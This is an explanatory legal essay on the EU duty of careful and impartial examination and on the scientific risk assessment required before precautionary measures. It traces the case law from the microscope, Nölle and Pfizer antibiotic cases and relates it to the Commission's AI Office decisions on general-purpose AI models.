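# The EU duty of careful examination and scientific risk assessment before precautionary measures, and what it requires of the AI Office

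## The institutions, courts and legal terms involved

The precautionary principle allows the institutions of the European Union (EU) to restrict a product or technology that may be dangerous before scientists can tell them how dangerous it is. An institution must first examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the case, which lawyers call the duty of careful examination (also the duty of care, or of diligence). It must also obtain as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the circumstances allow.

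Judges set these conditions in two cases. *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (Court of Justice, 1991) concerned customs duty on an electron microscope. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed. The conditions now matter for AI because the European Commission, the EU's executive, can place extra obligations on the most capable AI models, and can restrict them, while experts still disagree about how dangerous they are.

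### Who decides and who reviews

In most policy areas national authorities take the final decision, even when the rules are European. Hofmann, in *General Principles of EU law and EU administrative law*, gives the example of a Dutch customs officer in Rotterdam who classifies a cargo from Brazil for the whole Union. Where EU law authorises the Union to act for itself, the Commission does most of the administration. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, does some (it banned the antibiotics), and specialised agencies do a growing share.

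The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise companies that provide general-purpose AI models and to enforce their duties, according to the encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The Commission works through the AI Office, which follows the Commission's internal processes. The *Commission Decision establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the Commission's department for communication networks, content and technology, rather than an independent agency. Its staff develop methods for evaluating models, investigate possible infringements, respond to alerts from a panel of independent scientists and help to prepare decisions, but the binding decisions are legally the Commission's.

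A company that contests an AI Office decision sues the Commission, which answers in court for whatever the Office did or failed to do. Agencies that can take binding decisions, such as the European Chemicals Agency, generally have a board of appeal. Hofmann cites a 2023 judgment, *ACER v Aquind*, in which the Court of Justice required such boards to review the agency's decisions comprehensively. The AI Office has no such board, so a judge is the first outsider who can overturn a decision about an AI model.

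The General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, hears companies' challenges first. Vesterdorf (2008), a former president of the court, recounts that its first members took their oath on 25 September 1989 and that the governments had created it to improve the judicial protection of individuals. The older Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, under Article 256 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012) (the Treaty), so a company that loses an argument about the facts in the General Court can rarely reopen it.

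### How an annulment action works

The usual way to challenge an EU decision is an annulment action under Article 263 of the Treaty, in which the applicant asks the court to rule that an EU act is unlawful. The act must have legal effects, so recommendations and opinions cannot be challenged this way. A public warning that does not change anyone's rights or duties normally cannot be either, however much it hurts sales.

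The applicant must also have standing. Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can always sue. A company can sue over a decision addressed to it. It can challenge other acts only if they concern it directly and individually, or if they are regulatory acts that concern it directly and need no further implementing measures. A provider whose own model the Commission restricts will have little trouble showing standing, but a customer that had built its business on the model might struggle to do so.

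The applicant has two months to seek annulment, counted from the publication of the measure or from the day it received notice of it. The deadline matters because, as Hofmann points out, even an unlawful act stays valid and keeps its effects unless a court annuls it.

A court can annul an institution's act on four grounds: the institution lacked the competence to act, it infringed an essential procedural requirement, it infringed the Treaties or a rule of law relating to their application, or it misused its powers. Hofmann classes the duty of careful examination as an essential procedural requirement. If the action succeeds, the court declares the act void, though it may preserve some of its effects, and the institution must then do what is necessary to comply with the judgment. The court does not make the decision for the institution. The Commission may properly re-examine the matter and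 can sometimes reach the same result.

A second route runs through the national courts. Under Article 267 of the Treaty, a national judge who doubts the validity of an EU act can refer the question to the EU courts in Luxembourg, and a court of last instance must do so if it needs the answer to decide its case. Germany's Federal Finance Court referred the microscope case this way.

The Treaty also allows the opposite complaint, that an institution has wrongly failed to act. The wording of Article 265 lets private parties complain only that an institution failed to address an act *to them*. A company that objects to a restriction is thus better placed to reach the court than a citizen who thinks the Commission should have imposed one.

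### Discretion and limited review

Discretion is the room for judgment that the law leaves an institution. Judges in older cases called it a "power of appraisal". Where an institution has broad discretion, the EU courts ask only whether it committed a manifest error of assessment, misused its powers or clearly exceeded the limits of its discretion. A manifest error of assessment is an error so plain that a court can annul the decision without substituting its own view for the institution's. Misuse of powers means using a power for an improper purpose.

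Suppose specialists disagree about whether the same test results are alarming, and the Commission adopts the alarming reading. Under limited review, the judges ask whether the Commission's reading was tenable, not whether it was the better one.

This restraint has two justifications. The first is democratic. Hofmann explains that when the EU legislature makes social and political choices, the Court is reluctant to replace the legislature's assessment with its own, out of respect for the separation of powers. The second is technical and also applies to administrators. In the microscope case, the Court of Justice reasoned that the Commission could not carry out a task full of complex technical evaluations without some room for judgment.

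How much restraint the courts should show in a particular case is open to argument. In Hofmann's account, they review more closely where an institution has little or no discretion, as is often the case when it applies legislation to a single case, and where a measure restricts a fundamental right. A decision about one company's AI model applies legislation to a single case and restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which is a fundamental right, so the provider could ask for closer review on both grounds. The Commission would reply that judging the dangers of an AI model is among the most technically complex tasks in administration. Both arguments have merit, and the courts will probably review the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act strictly and its assessment of the evidence more lightly.

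Limited review could let an authority hide a careless or arbitrary decision behind its technical complexity. In the microscope case, the Court of Justice responded that procedural guarantees matter more where the institution has discretion. A judge who will not redo the science can still check who examined the evidence, whether they were competent to do so, whether the company had a chance to answer and whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. The Court held that without a record of these matters, it could not verify that the facts and legal conditions on which the discretion depends were present. Hofmann observes that when the Court reviews legislation, it also increasingly checks whether the institutions can show that they assessed a measure's proportionality themselves, for instance in an impact assessment.

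### Procedural rights and proportionality

Three requirements besides careful examination recur in the case law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the first two as part of the right to good administration.

Under the right to be heard, a person must be able to put their case to an institution before it takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and to comment on the facts and documents it relies on. To use this right, they need access to the file, subject to legitimate secrecy.

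The statement of reasons is the institution's written explanation of its decision. It must set out the reasoning clearly enough for those affected to defend their rights and for the court to review the decision.

Proportionality limits the content of a measure. The measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, the institution must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

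The Charter right to a hearing covers individual measures. Hofmann notes that it is less clear who has a right to a hearing when an institution adopts a general rule, such as a ban on a substance. A company that faces a decision about its own AI model therefore has a stronger claim to a hearing than a maker of feed additives that faces a general ban.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows institutions to take protective measures while the existence or extent of a risk is still scientifically uncertain. The Treaty mentions it only in the title on the environment, where Article 191 bases environmental policy on this principle and others, such as preventive action and "the polluter should pay". The article also requires the Union to take account of the available scientific and technical data, and of the potential benefits and costs of both action and inaction. The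 article does not define the precautionary principle.

Lawyers have nevertheless applied precaution well beyond the environment, relying on two other provisions. Article 114(3) of the Treaty requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes internal-market laws on health, safety, the environment or consumers, and to take account of new scientific facts. Article 168(1) requires a high level of human health protection in all Union policies. Neither provision mentions precaution, but an institution with a duty to protect health at a high level cannot always wait for proof of harm. In its 1998 ruling on the Commission's ban on British beef exports over mad cow disease, the Court of Justice accepted that institutions may protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. Garnett and Parsons (2017) write in *Multi-Case Review of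 the Application of the Precautionary Principle* that the principle began as a basis for environmental protection and now extends to public health and consumer safety.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2 February 2000) sets out how the Commission intends to use the principle. It is guidance and cannot alter the Treaty or legislation. The Commission wanted to explain when it would act on incomplete science and to discourage governments from using precaution as an excuse for protectionism.

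Its central distinction is between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment is the work of scientists, and the Commission divided it into four steps:

- hazard identification, which establishes what agent might cause harm;
- hazard characterisation, which determines the nature and severity of the harm and, if possible, how it varies with the dose;
- appraisal of exposure, which estimates how likely people or the environment are to come into contact with the agent;
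- risk characterisation, which combines the other three into an estimate of how probable, frequent and severe the harm will be, with the uncertainties stated.

Risk management means deciding what to do with the result of a risk assessment. The European Commission calls judging how much risk a society should accept an "eminently political responsibility". The precautionary principle is part of risk management, and it differs from the caution that scientists build into their own estimates, for example when they include a safety factor in an acceptable daily intake.

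Scientific assessment and political decision are not fully separate. Where data are poor, the European Commission allows assessors to adopt a worst-case hypothesis, and it concedes that combining several such hypotheses will exaggerate the real risk. The scientists may therefore have partly decided how cautious to be before the politicians consider the question. This is one reason the Commission insists that assessors state their uncertainties and explain the assumptions they used to fill gaps in the data.

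Precaution in this scheme begins with a scientific evaluation "as complete as possible". The evaluation must identify a potential danger, but it need not prove cause and effect or quantify the probability of harm. Decision-makers should take account of a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible. The precautionary principle can never justify an arbitrary decision. Any measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, and they must not aim at zero risk. They must also rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. A total ban may be the only possible response in some cases, though it would be excessive in others, and doing nothing can also be a legitimate decision.

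The European Commission was vaguer about the minimum assessment required. It said an authority should attempt all four steps before it acts, but accepted that a comprehensive assessment will not always be possible. It did not say how little would be too little, which left that question to the courts. Leonelli (2020), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion. This usefully corrects the common view that the principle is simply a licence to regulate.

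### General-purpose AI models and the two decisions

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The question of how much the Commission must find out before deciding arises for two kinds of decision, designations and restrictions. A designation is a decision that a model poses systemic risk, which gives the provider extra duties. A restriction limits a model's availability on the EU market or requires the provider to withdraw it.

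## The duty to examine carefully and impartially

The leading judgment on how thoroughly an EU institution must investigate before it decides arose from a dispute over customs duty. Between June 1979 and March 1981, the Technical University of Munich imported a scanning electron microscope from a manufacturer in Tokyo for research into electrochemical processes, minerals, food chemistry and plastics. The Munich customs office initially admitted the microscope duty-free, but in 1982 it reversed its decision and demanded DM 31,110 in duty and DM 3,746 in import turnover tax.

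EU legislation exempted scientific instruments that universities imported for non-commercial use from customs duty, unless a manufacturer in the Community (the EU's predecessor) made one of equivalent scientific value. When the university objected to the bill, the customs office passed the question to the Commission. On 5 July 1983 the Commission decided that the PSEM 500 X, which Philips made in the Netherlands, was equivalent. The university sued, and the case reached Germany's Federal Finance Court.

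The German judges were unhappy that the Court of Justice gave such decisions only limited review. Mendes, in *Discretion, Care and Public Interests in the EU Administration*, quotes their objection that a wrong decision would stand merely because the mistake was not obvious, and that the Commission would be safer from challenge the harder the technical question was. They doubted that this was compatible with effective legal protection and asked the Court whether the Commission's decision was valid.

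On 21 November 1991 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court examined how the Commission had reached its view, and found fault with its experts, its treatment of the university and its reasons. It did not decide whether the Philips microscope was equivalent.

### What the Commission got wrong

The Commission had consulted a group of experts, and it admitted in court that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information about the apparatus. The Court of Justice held that such a group cannot do its job properly unless its members know the fields in which scientists use the apparatus, or take advice from people who do. Neither the minutes of the group's meeting nor the court hearing showed that any member knew the university's fields well enough or had consulted someone who did. The Commission had therefore breached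 its duty of careful examination.

The judges had no proof either way of the experts' competence, and they held this against the Commission. Craig (2021), in *Article 41*, a commentary on the Charter's right to good administration, summarises the case as reliance on experts who lacked the requisite knowledge, but the ruling was slightly different and harsher because the Commission lost without proof that its experts were incompetent. An authority that depends entirely on outside advice must therefore be able to show who its advisers were and what they knew, which matters when the AI Office relies on outside scientists.

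The university also had no chance to be heard, because the customs regulation did not let an importer explain its position to the experts, see the information before them or comment on their recommendation. Yet the importer knew best what the instrument had to do. The Court held that the Commission had to compare the two microscopes in light of the university's description of its research projects. A microscope that is equivalent for examining minerals might be useless for biological samples. Even though the regulation did not mention such a right, the university was entitled to put its case during the procedure before the Commission and, where necessary, to comment on the documents the Commission used.

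The Commission's stated reasons were even weaker. It copied the wording of its December 1981 decision and gave no adequate scientific explanation of why the Philips instrument matched the Japanese one. A reader could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake, so the university could hardly challenge the decision and a judge could hardly review it.

### From complexity to procedure

The Court justified all this in paragraphs 13 and 14, which EU judges still cite. It reasoned that institutions need discretion to make complex evaluations, and that procedural guarantees matter more where they have it, because "only in this way" can a court verify that the conditions for using that discretion were present. The argument also depends on a premise that those paragraphs do not state, which is that courts review the substance of discretionary decisions only lightly. This practice had troubled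 the German court.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from complexity to discretion. Hofmann, in *The Interdependencies between Delegation, Discretion and the Duty of Care*, notes that the EU courts have never defined "complexity", and he suspects the word is a misnomer. Judges can read a technical file. In his view, restraint is justified because the Treaty or the legislature has given certain decisions to a body with the expertise and the mandate to take them. If he is right, difficulty alone does not give the Commission discretion, and the legislation must have left it a choice.

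There was hardly any such choice in the microscope case. The question was whether the Philips instrument could do the university's work, and if no Community instrument could, the university was entitled to its exemption. The Court held that the authorities could refuse the exemption only if their investigation had established equivalence "for certain", which is an odd standard for a power of appraisal. Mendes explains that some continental legal systems separate technical judgment of this kind from discretion in the strict sense, which means choosing between competing public interests. She doubts that anyone can keep the two apart in practice. She is plainly right about many decisions. For example, whether a threat to public health is serious enough to justify suspending imports of wild birds is both a technical and a political question. The Court's reasoning therefore fits decisions about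 risk better than it fits the microscope case, where the Court adopted it.

Light review is a policy that the courts chose, not an automatic consequence of discretion. Hofmann thinks they should confine it to exceptional cases because the treaties require them to ensure that the law is observed. He also sees a tendency in recent judgments to accept claims of wide discretion less often. In merger cases since *Tetra Laval* (2005), judges have examined the Commission's economic evidence quite closely. The Court of Justice could have agreed outright with the German court's 1990 suggestion that fact-finding should not escape judicial review, but it tightened the procedure instead.

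If one accepts light review, the conclusion about procedure is sound, but "only in this way" goes too far, because a court can also appoint its own expert. A good procedure also does not guarantee a good answer. A well-chosen group that had listened to the university might still have misjudged the Philips instrument, and the judges would probably not have noticed.

Procedural review also has a drawback, because a court can annul a correct decision over how an institution made it. German law avoids this in many cases. Hofmann (2020) notes in *Between Discretion and Proportionality* that German administrative courts may not annul a decision for a procedural flaw that did not affect its content. The Court of Justice did not ask whether a better group of experts would have reached a different view, and perhaps it could not have. Without competent scientists in the group and without the university's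 account of its experiments, nobody knew the right answer.

### From coal and steel to the Charter

The idea is older than the formula, and Hofmann traces it to *Netherlands v High Authority* (European Court of Justice, 1955). The High Authority ran the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's first forerunner, and the Dutch government was challenging its decision to fix maximum prices. The treaty required the Authority to carry out studies and consultations first, which the Court saw as a way to ensure that it acted "with all due care and prudence". The judges asked whether the Authority had collected the information the treaty required, and whether its findings supported its decision. They did not simply accept its statement that it had held the consultations.

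Karl Roemer, the advocate general (an officer who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules), had proposed the approach that reappeared in 1991. The Authority would have wide discretion over the substance, and in return it would have to follow the procedure strictly, including what he called a "particularly extensive duty of examination and consultation".

Craig lists judgments from the early 1960s onwards, on cartels and later on state aid, that already required care in individual decisions. Hofmann may therefore overstate the gap in describing the 1955 ruling as almost forgotten until the 1990s. In 1991, lawyers gained a general formula that they could cite in any field.

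They gained it from two cases involving Eugen Nölle, whose firm imported paintbrushes from China. The first, *Nölle*, was decided a few weeks before the microscope ruling and concerned an anti-dumping duty, which is a charge on goods that exporters sell abroad below their normal value. Since market forces did not set Chinese prices, the institutions calculated a normal value from producers in Sri Lanka. Nölle argued that Taiwan was a better comparison. The Court found that the institutions had not examined his suggestion with the necessary care and declared the anti-dumping duty invalid. Nölle then sued for compensation, and in 1995 the Court of First Instance called the principle of care "a rule protecting individuals", which Hofmann treats as a turning point. The Dutch government's case had been a dispute between public authorities, but now a private firm could argue that an institution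 owed it a duty of care.

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights turned this case law into a written right. The Explanations to the Charter list *Technische Universität München* and the *Nölle* compensation ruling among the article's sources. Article 41 gives every person the right to have EU bodies handle their affairs "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time". Its list of what this right includes does not mention careful examination, but Craig argues that the list is not exhaustive and that careful consideration of a person's case falls under the general duty to act fairly. The EU courts reach the same result by treating the duty of careful examination as inherent in the principle of sound administration. That principle also binds national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law, whereas Article 41 applies only to EU bodies.

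The courts have been less generous to complainants who want the Commission to act against someone else. In *Sytraval* (1995), a dispute over a complaint about state aid, the Court of First Instance held that the Commission had to consider even the objections that the complainant would have raised if it had seen the Commission's information. On appeal in 1998, the Court of Justice narrowed this duty, holding that the Commission need not debate with a complainant, although it may have to look beyond the facts the complainant supplied. In *T-Mobile Austria* (2005), the Court of Justice again overturned a broad reading of what complainants could demand. Craig concludes that the boundaries of the duty remain uncertain. They are clearest for the person whom a decision directly harms.

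### How much, how reliable, and what it supports

Hofmann makes the duty to examine "all the relevant aspects" of a case more manageable by dividing it into three elements: the quantity of the information, its quality, and whether it can support the decision.

The institution must collect all the information that may bear on the measure. Relevance depends on the legislation under which it acts, on general principles of EU law and on Treaty provisions that apply to every policy, such as the requirement of a high level of health protection. The institution may not simply wait for the parties to bring evidence. It sometimes has to look into matters that nobody raised and consult sources it can be expected to have, such as the EU's own published statistics. It must also find out whose interests the decision may affect.

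The quality of information depends on its source and how the institution obtained it. The courts ask for the most reliable information possible, and in health cases such as *Pfizer* they have demanded the best scientific information available. An institution that lacks the necessary knowledge must seek outside scientific expertise, even where the legislation does not require it to.

Under the last element, which Hofmann calls cognitive, a judge asks whether the facts the institution established are "capable of substantiating the conclusions" it drew. Hofmann considers this more than a test of plausibility. A decision can look reasonable even though the evidence in the file cannot support it.

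The microscope decision met none of the requirements. The Commission lacked information because it had not obtained the university's account of its research. The information it did have was unreliable because it could not show that its experts were competent. It had also copied its reasons from an older case, so no one could see how the evidence supported the conclusion.

The same elements matter for proportionality. To choose the least onerous measure, an institution has to investigate what the alternatives would achieve and what burdens they would impose. In *Animal Trading Company* (2013), a claim by bird traders against the Commission, the General Court inferred a breach of proportionality from a breach of the duty of care. Mendes reports that the judges described in some detail what the Commission should have investigated but had not.

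The duty to examine carefully does not specify when an institution may stop gathering information. The Court of Justice has referred to "the most complete and reliable information possible". Taken literally, that standard would postpone many decisions for ever, since one more study nearly always adds something. But what is possible depends on the time available, the state of the science and how much harm a delay might do. In the microscope case there was no emergency, and the Commission could have found a chemist to consult. A regulator facing a new hazard may have neither enough time nor anyone who fully understands the hazard.

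### What "impartially" adds

An examination can be thorough but still biased, for example if an authority carefully reads ten studies that it commissioned only from people who share its suspicions. The requirement of impartiality is meant to prevent this, and it has two parts. According to Craig, subjective impartiality rules out bias or personal prejudice, and objective impartiality requires guarantees sufficient to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias in the institution. A company that relies on objective impartiality does not have to prove what an official was thinking.

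In *Technische Universität München*, the judges named care and impartiality together and did not say which the Commission had neglected. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the experts favoured Philips, so the case is about care rather than impartiality.

*Ziegler v Commission* (2013), which Craig cites for the two-part test, concerned the appearance of bias. The Commission had fined Ziegler, a Belgian removals firm, for its part in a cartel. Ziegler argued that the Commission could not judge the matter impartially because it paid for its own staff to move house and was therefore a victim of the cartel. The Court of Justice applied the objective test and rejected the argument. If being a customer disqualified the Commission, it could not pursue any cartel that had raised the price of something it bought.

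The judgment shows that a general institutional interest in the outcome, such as the Commission's unavoidable interest as a customer of removals firms, is not enough to raise a legitimate doubt. An authority cannot rely on the judgment to defend a connection that is closer and easier to avoid, such as using an adviser with a stake in a competitor of the company under examination.

### Careful examination, hearings and reasons

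In 1991, the Court of Justice listed careful examination alongside the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons, and lawyers often plead all three together. They are separate requirements, and an institution can satisfy one while breaching another.

The duty of careful examination is separate from the right to be heard and the duty to state reasons, so officials can meet one and still breach another. If they let a company speak for a whole afternoon and then disregard its evidence, they have heard it but have not examined the case carefully. If they study every document and consult the best specialists but never tell the company what they are relying on, they have denied it the right to comment, even if the examination was excellent. They can also write a polished statement of reasons for a decision that rests on too little evidence.

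The duties also apply to different kinds of act. Careful examination applies to general rules as well as individual measures, but Craig notes that the courts have consistently refused to extend the right to be heard to general rules unless the Treaty or legislation provides for consultation. In *Arizona Chemical* (2005), the General Court described the duty of careful examination for general rules as "essentially an objective procedural guarantee". In practice, a breach does not by itself give a company standing to challenge a general rule, because too many others could make the same complaint, though a company with standing on another ground may rely on the breach.

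In court, the three again tend to be hard to tell apart, mostly because judges learn about the investigation from the stated reasons and the file. An institution that examined everything but kept no record of it will struggle to prove that it did, as the Commission found with the minutes of its expert group.

### What follows from a breach

Courts usually annul a decision made in breach of this duty, and they do not first ask whether the institution's carelessness was manifest. In *Dyson* (2015), a dispute about energy labels for vacuum cleaners, the General Court did, however, apply the manifest-error test to the duty of care. Hofmann regards this as a misunderstanding of the duty's purpose. Procedure is supposed to make up for lenient review of the substance, so reviewing it leniently too would leave the applicant with very little protection. The Court of Justice overturned the judgment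 in 2017, finding that the General Court had distorted Dyson's case.

Damages are possible but much harder to get. Nölle, whose case established that the duty protects individuals, was awarded none. Article 41 guarantees compensation for harm that the EU's institutions cause, on the same conditions as Article 340 of the Treaty. A claimant normally has five years to sue and, as Craig explains, need not have had the measure annulled first, unless the claim is really an attempt to undo a measure that has become final. The breach must also be sufficiently serious. This means that the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion, though a simple infringement of the law may be enough if it had little or no discretion. In *European Ombudsman v Staelen* (2017) the Court of Justice confirmed that a lack of diligence can support a claim, but only if it is sufficiently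 serious.

A company that loses sales because the Commission misjudged a complicated risk may therefore be able to have the decision annulled, but it cannot count on compensation for the lost sales.

### Facts and public interests

Mendes accepts that the courts have made this duty a powerful check on how institutions handle facts, but she objects that they use it to check almost nothing else.

Mendes argues that legislation gives an authority discretion so that it can pursue certain public interests, and that those interests determine which facts matter. One of her examples is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which may temporarily restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) to protect financial stability, but must also consider market efficiency. Accurate data cannot settle how much efficiency to give up for how much stability. Yet the courts ask whether the information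 was accurate and complete and whether it supports the conclusion, and they largely leave the weighing of interests alone. Proportionality review should make them consider those interests, but she argues that in practice it often becomes another inquiry into whether the authority studied the facts.

She adds that the choice of who gathers the facts can favour some interests before any decision is made. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, dealt with such a case in 2013. A complainant objected that car and oil companies dominated an expert platform that advised the Commission on biofuels research, to the detriment of the environment and of communities in the countries that grew the crops. The Commission answered that the platform's advice had no technological bias. The Ombudsman found this answer too narrow, because the directive on biofuels also required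 attention to environmental and social effects. He asked the Commission to explain how it ensured that these interests were properly considered, without telling it whom to appoint. The Commission agreed to make the platform's recommendations more objective.

Mendes similarly thinks that judges should find a decision unlawful, even if it is technically accurate, when the authority reached it without considering an interest that the law protects. She concedes that courts could end up making policy, but thinks they can check whether an authority considered an interest without choosing the outcome themselves.

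Hofmann replies by comparing her criticism with one from the opposite direction. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to accept the Court of Justice's ruling upholding a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The German judges called the Court of Justice's review "incomprehensible" and demanded an overall weighing of the programme's economic effects. Hofmann places the duty of care between the two positions. An institution must show that it really tried to establish where the public interest lies and that its measure can serve that interest, but the judge need not repeat the balancing. In his earlier chapter he wrote that the factors an institution must examine include public and private interests as well as technical facts. On that reading, an authority that never looked at a protected interest has failed to examine all the relevant aspects of the case.

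This answers much of the objection. A court could even treat the biofuels complaint as a case of unreliable sources, under Hofmann's heading of quality. But he seems to misread Mendes as wanting authorities to have more freedom to define the public interest, when she wants the law to bind them more tightly. Her account of what the courts have done is also more convincing than his. In *Gauweiler* (2015), on an earlier programme of the same bank, the Court of Justice held that "nothing more can be required" of the bank than to use its expertise with care and accuracy.

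Hofmann and Mendes disagree about what else a judge should check once an authority has considered every interest that the law protects. Hofmann would have the judge check only that the evidence supports the decision. Mendes also wants the result to reflect a balanced composition of those interests, but it is hard to see how a judge could test for balance without deciding how much each interest should weigh.

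## The scientific risk assessment required before precautionary action

In 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics used in chicken feed, although no scientist could tell it whether their use would one day stop medicines from working in hospitals. In the microscope case, a competent chemist could have told the Commission what it needed to know. Two manufacturers sued over the ban, and the Court of First Instance used their cases to set out how much scientific evidence an EU institution needs before it takes a precautionary measure.

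### Four antibiotics in animal feed

For decades farmers had mixed very low doses of antibiotics into the feed of growing poultry, pigs and calves. The animals gained weight faster and needed less food to reach slaughter weight. The danger is that bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can become resistant to it, and sometimes to related antibiotics too (cross-resistance). If resistant bacteria or their genes passed from farm animals to people, doctors might be unable to treat some infections.

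Pfizer Animal Health was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had used for more than thirty years only to make animals grow faster. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that also includes medicines for people. French doctors prescribed one of these, pristinamycin, and drugmakers had recently developed another, Synercid, which was not yet authorised in the EU. These medicines were little used, but the Court of First Instance explained in *Pfizer* that they mattered because two bacteria that cause dangerous infections in hospital patients were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment. Synercid might be the last resort against them.

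The companion case, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), concerned bacitracin zinc. Doctors used it mainly to treat skin infections, though some publications suggested it might also work against vancomycin-resistant bacteria. Alpharma was its only manufacturer in the European Economic Area.

Denmark and Sweden had forced the EU to reconsider its rules on antibiotics in feed. In January 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed on its territory. EU law allowed a member state to do this temporarily if it had new grounds for seeing a danger. Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995, had negotiated the right to keep its own restrictions on antibiotics in feed until 31 December 1998. The EU had to decide by then whether to change its rules as Sweden wanted.

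On 17 December 1998, two weeks before the deadline, the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98. It banned virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate as feed additives and left four other antibiotics on the market, according to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council also told the Commission to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000, when the first results of a surveillance programme were due.

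### The evidence in December 1998

Experts broadly agreed that doctors' excessive and inappropriate use of antibiotics was the main cause of resistance in people. Most also accepted that growth promoters contributed to it. They disagreed about how likely resistance was to pass from animals to people, and how much such a transfer would matter. The companies and the Council accepted that nobody had yet proved it for virginiamycin or bacitracin zinc.

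The evidence on virginiamycin was incomplete but substantial. Denmark's state veterinary laboratory reported many signs that the additive favoured resistant strains of *Enterococcus faecium*, one of the two hospital bacteria, in pigs and chickens. Scientists had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and from French hospital patients. Danish researchers later reported that the gene could move between strains of the bacterium in the guts of living rats. But the laboratory conceded that there was no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins. Pfizer argued that the studies had methodological flaws and that new samples from patients contradicted the theory. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition also saw no immediate risk in Denmark, but the Council did not follow its opinion.

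Much less was known about bacitracin zinc. Chickens that had eaten it carried a higher percentage of resistant *E. faecium* than chickens that had not. But the report Sweden submitted in support of a ban concluded that the available information was "too scarce for an assessment of the possible risks" to human and animal health. The Council could also rely on more general advice from a World Health Organization meeting in Berlin in October 1997, which had recommended that farmers stop using any growth promoter that doctors used or might use.

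Pfizer complained that the Council had applied a "zero risk" test. It called this a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof, because no company can show that a substance will never harm anyone. It warned that such a test would soon paralyse innovation, and wanted the institutions to show that the risk was probable. The Council denied seeking zero risk. It argued that once new evidence pointed to a serious danger, the maker of an authorised additive had to be able to show that the product was still safe.

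The companies lost both cases on 11 September 2002, after the court's president had refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending. Segnana (2002) compares the two judgments paragraph by paragraph in *The Precautionary Principle*. The judges used the same words in both judgments on the main points.

### Between conjecture and proof

In *Pfizer*, the court ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified (paragraph 143). It also held that a risk assessment need not give the institutions conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious the harm would be (paragraph 142).

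The court largely accepted Pfizer's argument about zero risk. It agreed that nobody can prove an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so an institution that could act on a bare possibility of risk could ban anything. It thought a zero-risk standard was even less suitable for additives, because companies already needed authorisation before selling them. The manufacturers had passed that precautionary check, and the institutions needed more than general unease to withdraw the authorisation.

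The second limit follows from the purpose of precaution. If the Council had to wait for proof, it could act only after resistant infections had begun to kill patients, when a ban might be useless. For a precautionary measure to be lawful, the available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, but they need not fully demonstrate it.

The court then defined a hazard as any product or process capable of harming health. Risk depends on how likely use of the product is to cause harm, and the data must support an assessment of both that likelihood and how serious the harm would be. Petrol is always a hazard, but it poses a much lower risk in a sealed tank than in an open bucket beside a stove.

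The Council had argued that it needed no quantitative assessment, and the court upheld the ban although nobody had calculated how often resistance would spread to people. A reasoned judgment that harm is a serious possibility must therefore be enough, even though the court's reference to assessing the "degree" of probability suggests that somebody must measure it. But a regulator with good figures could hardly ignore them, because the court also required it to use the best scientific information available.

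### The scientific steps and the political choice

For the scientific work the court adopted the four steps that the Commission also uses. Applied to virginiamycin, they look roughly like this:

- To identify the hazard, scientists ask whether the additive makes bacteria in animals resistant to medicines that people need.
- To characterise it, they ask what happens to patients when those medicines fail.
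- To assess exposure, they estimate how often people take in the resistant bacteria, and whether the bacteria or their genes then establish themselves in the human gut.
- To characterise the risk, they combine these answers and say how likely treatment failures are, how serious they would be and how sure anyone can be of the estimate.

In 1998 the biggest gap in the risk assessment was at the exposure step. The scientific committee said it could not make a full assessment without figures for how much resistance spread from livestock. The institutions must give the scientific risk assessment to experts, whose advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency.

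The court held that the institutions, not scientists, must set the level of probability and severity of harm that they consider unacceptable for society. In setting it, they may consider how bad the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it would be reversible, whether it might appear only after a delay and how concrete the risk looks on current knowledge. The Treaty requires a high level of health protection, but not necessarily the highest that is technically possible.

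The judges called both the political choice and the scientific work parts of "risk assessment", which is confusing, especially since they also said the two must be kept distinct. In principle, the institution decides how much risk it will tolerate, scientists estimate the risk, and the institution compares the estimate with its limit.

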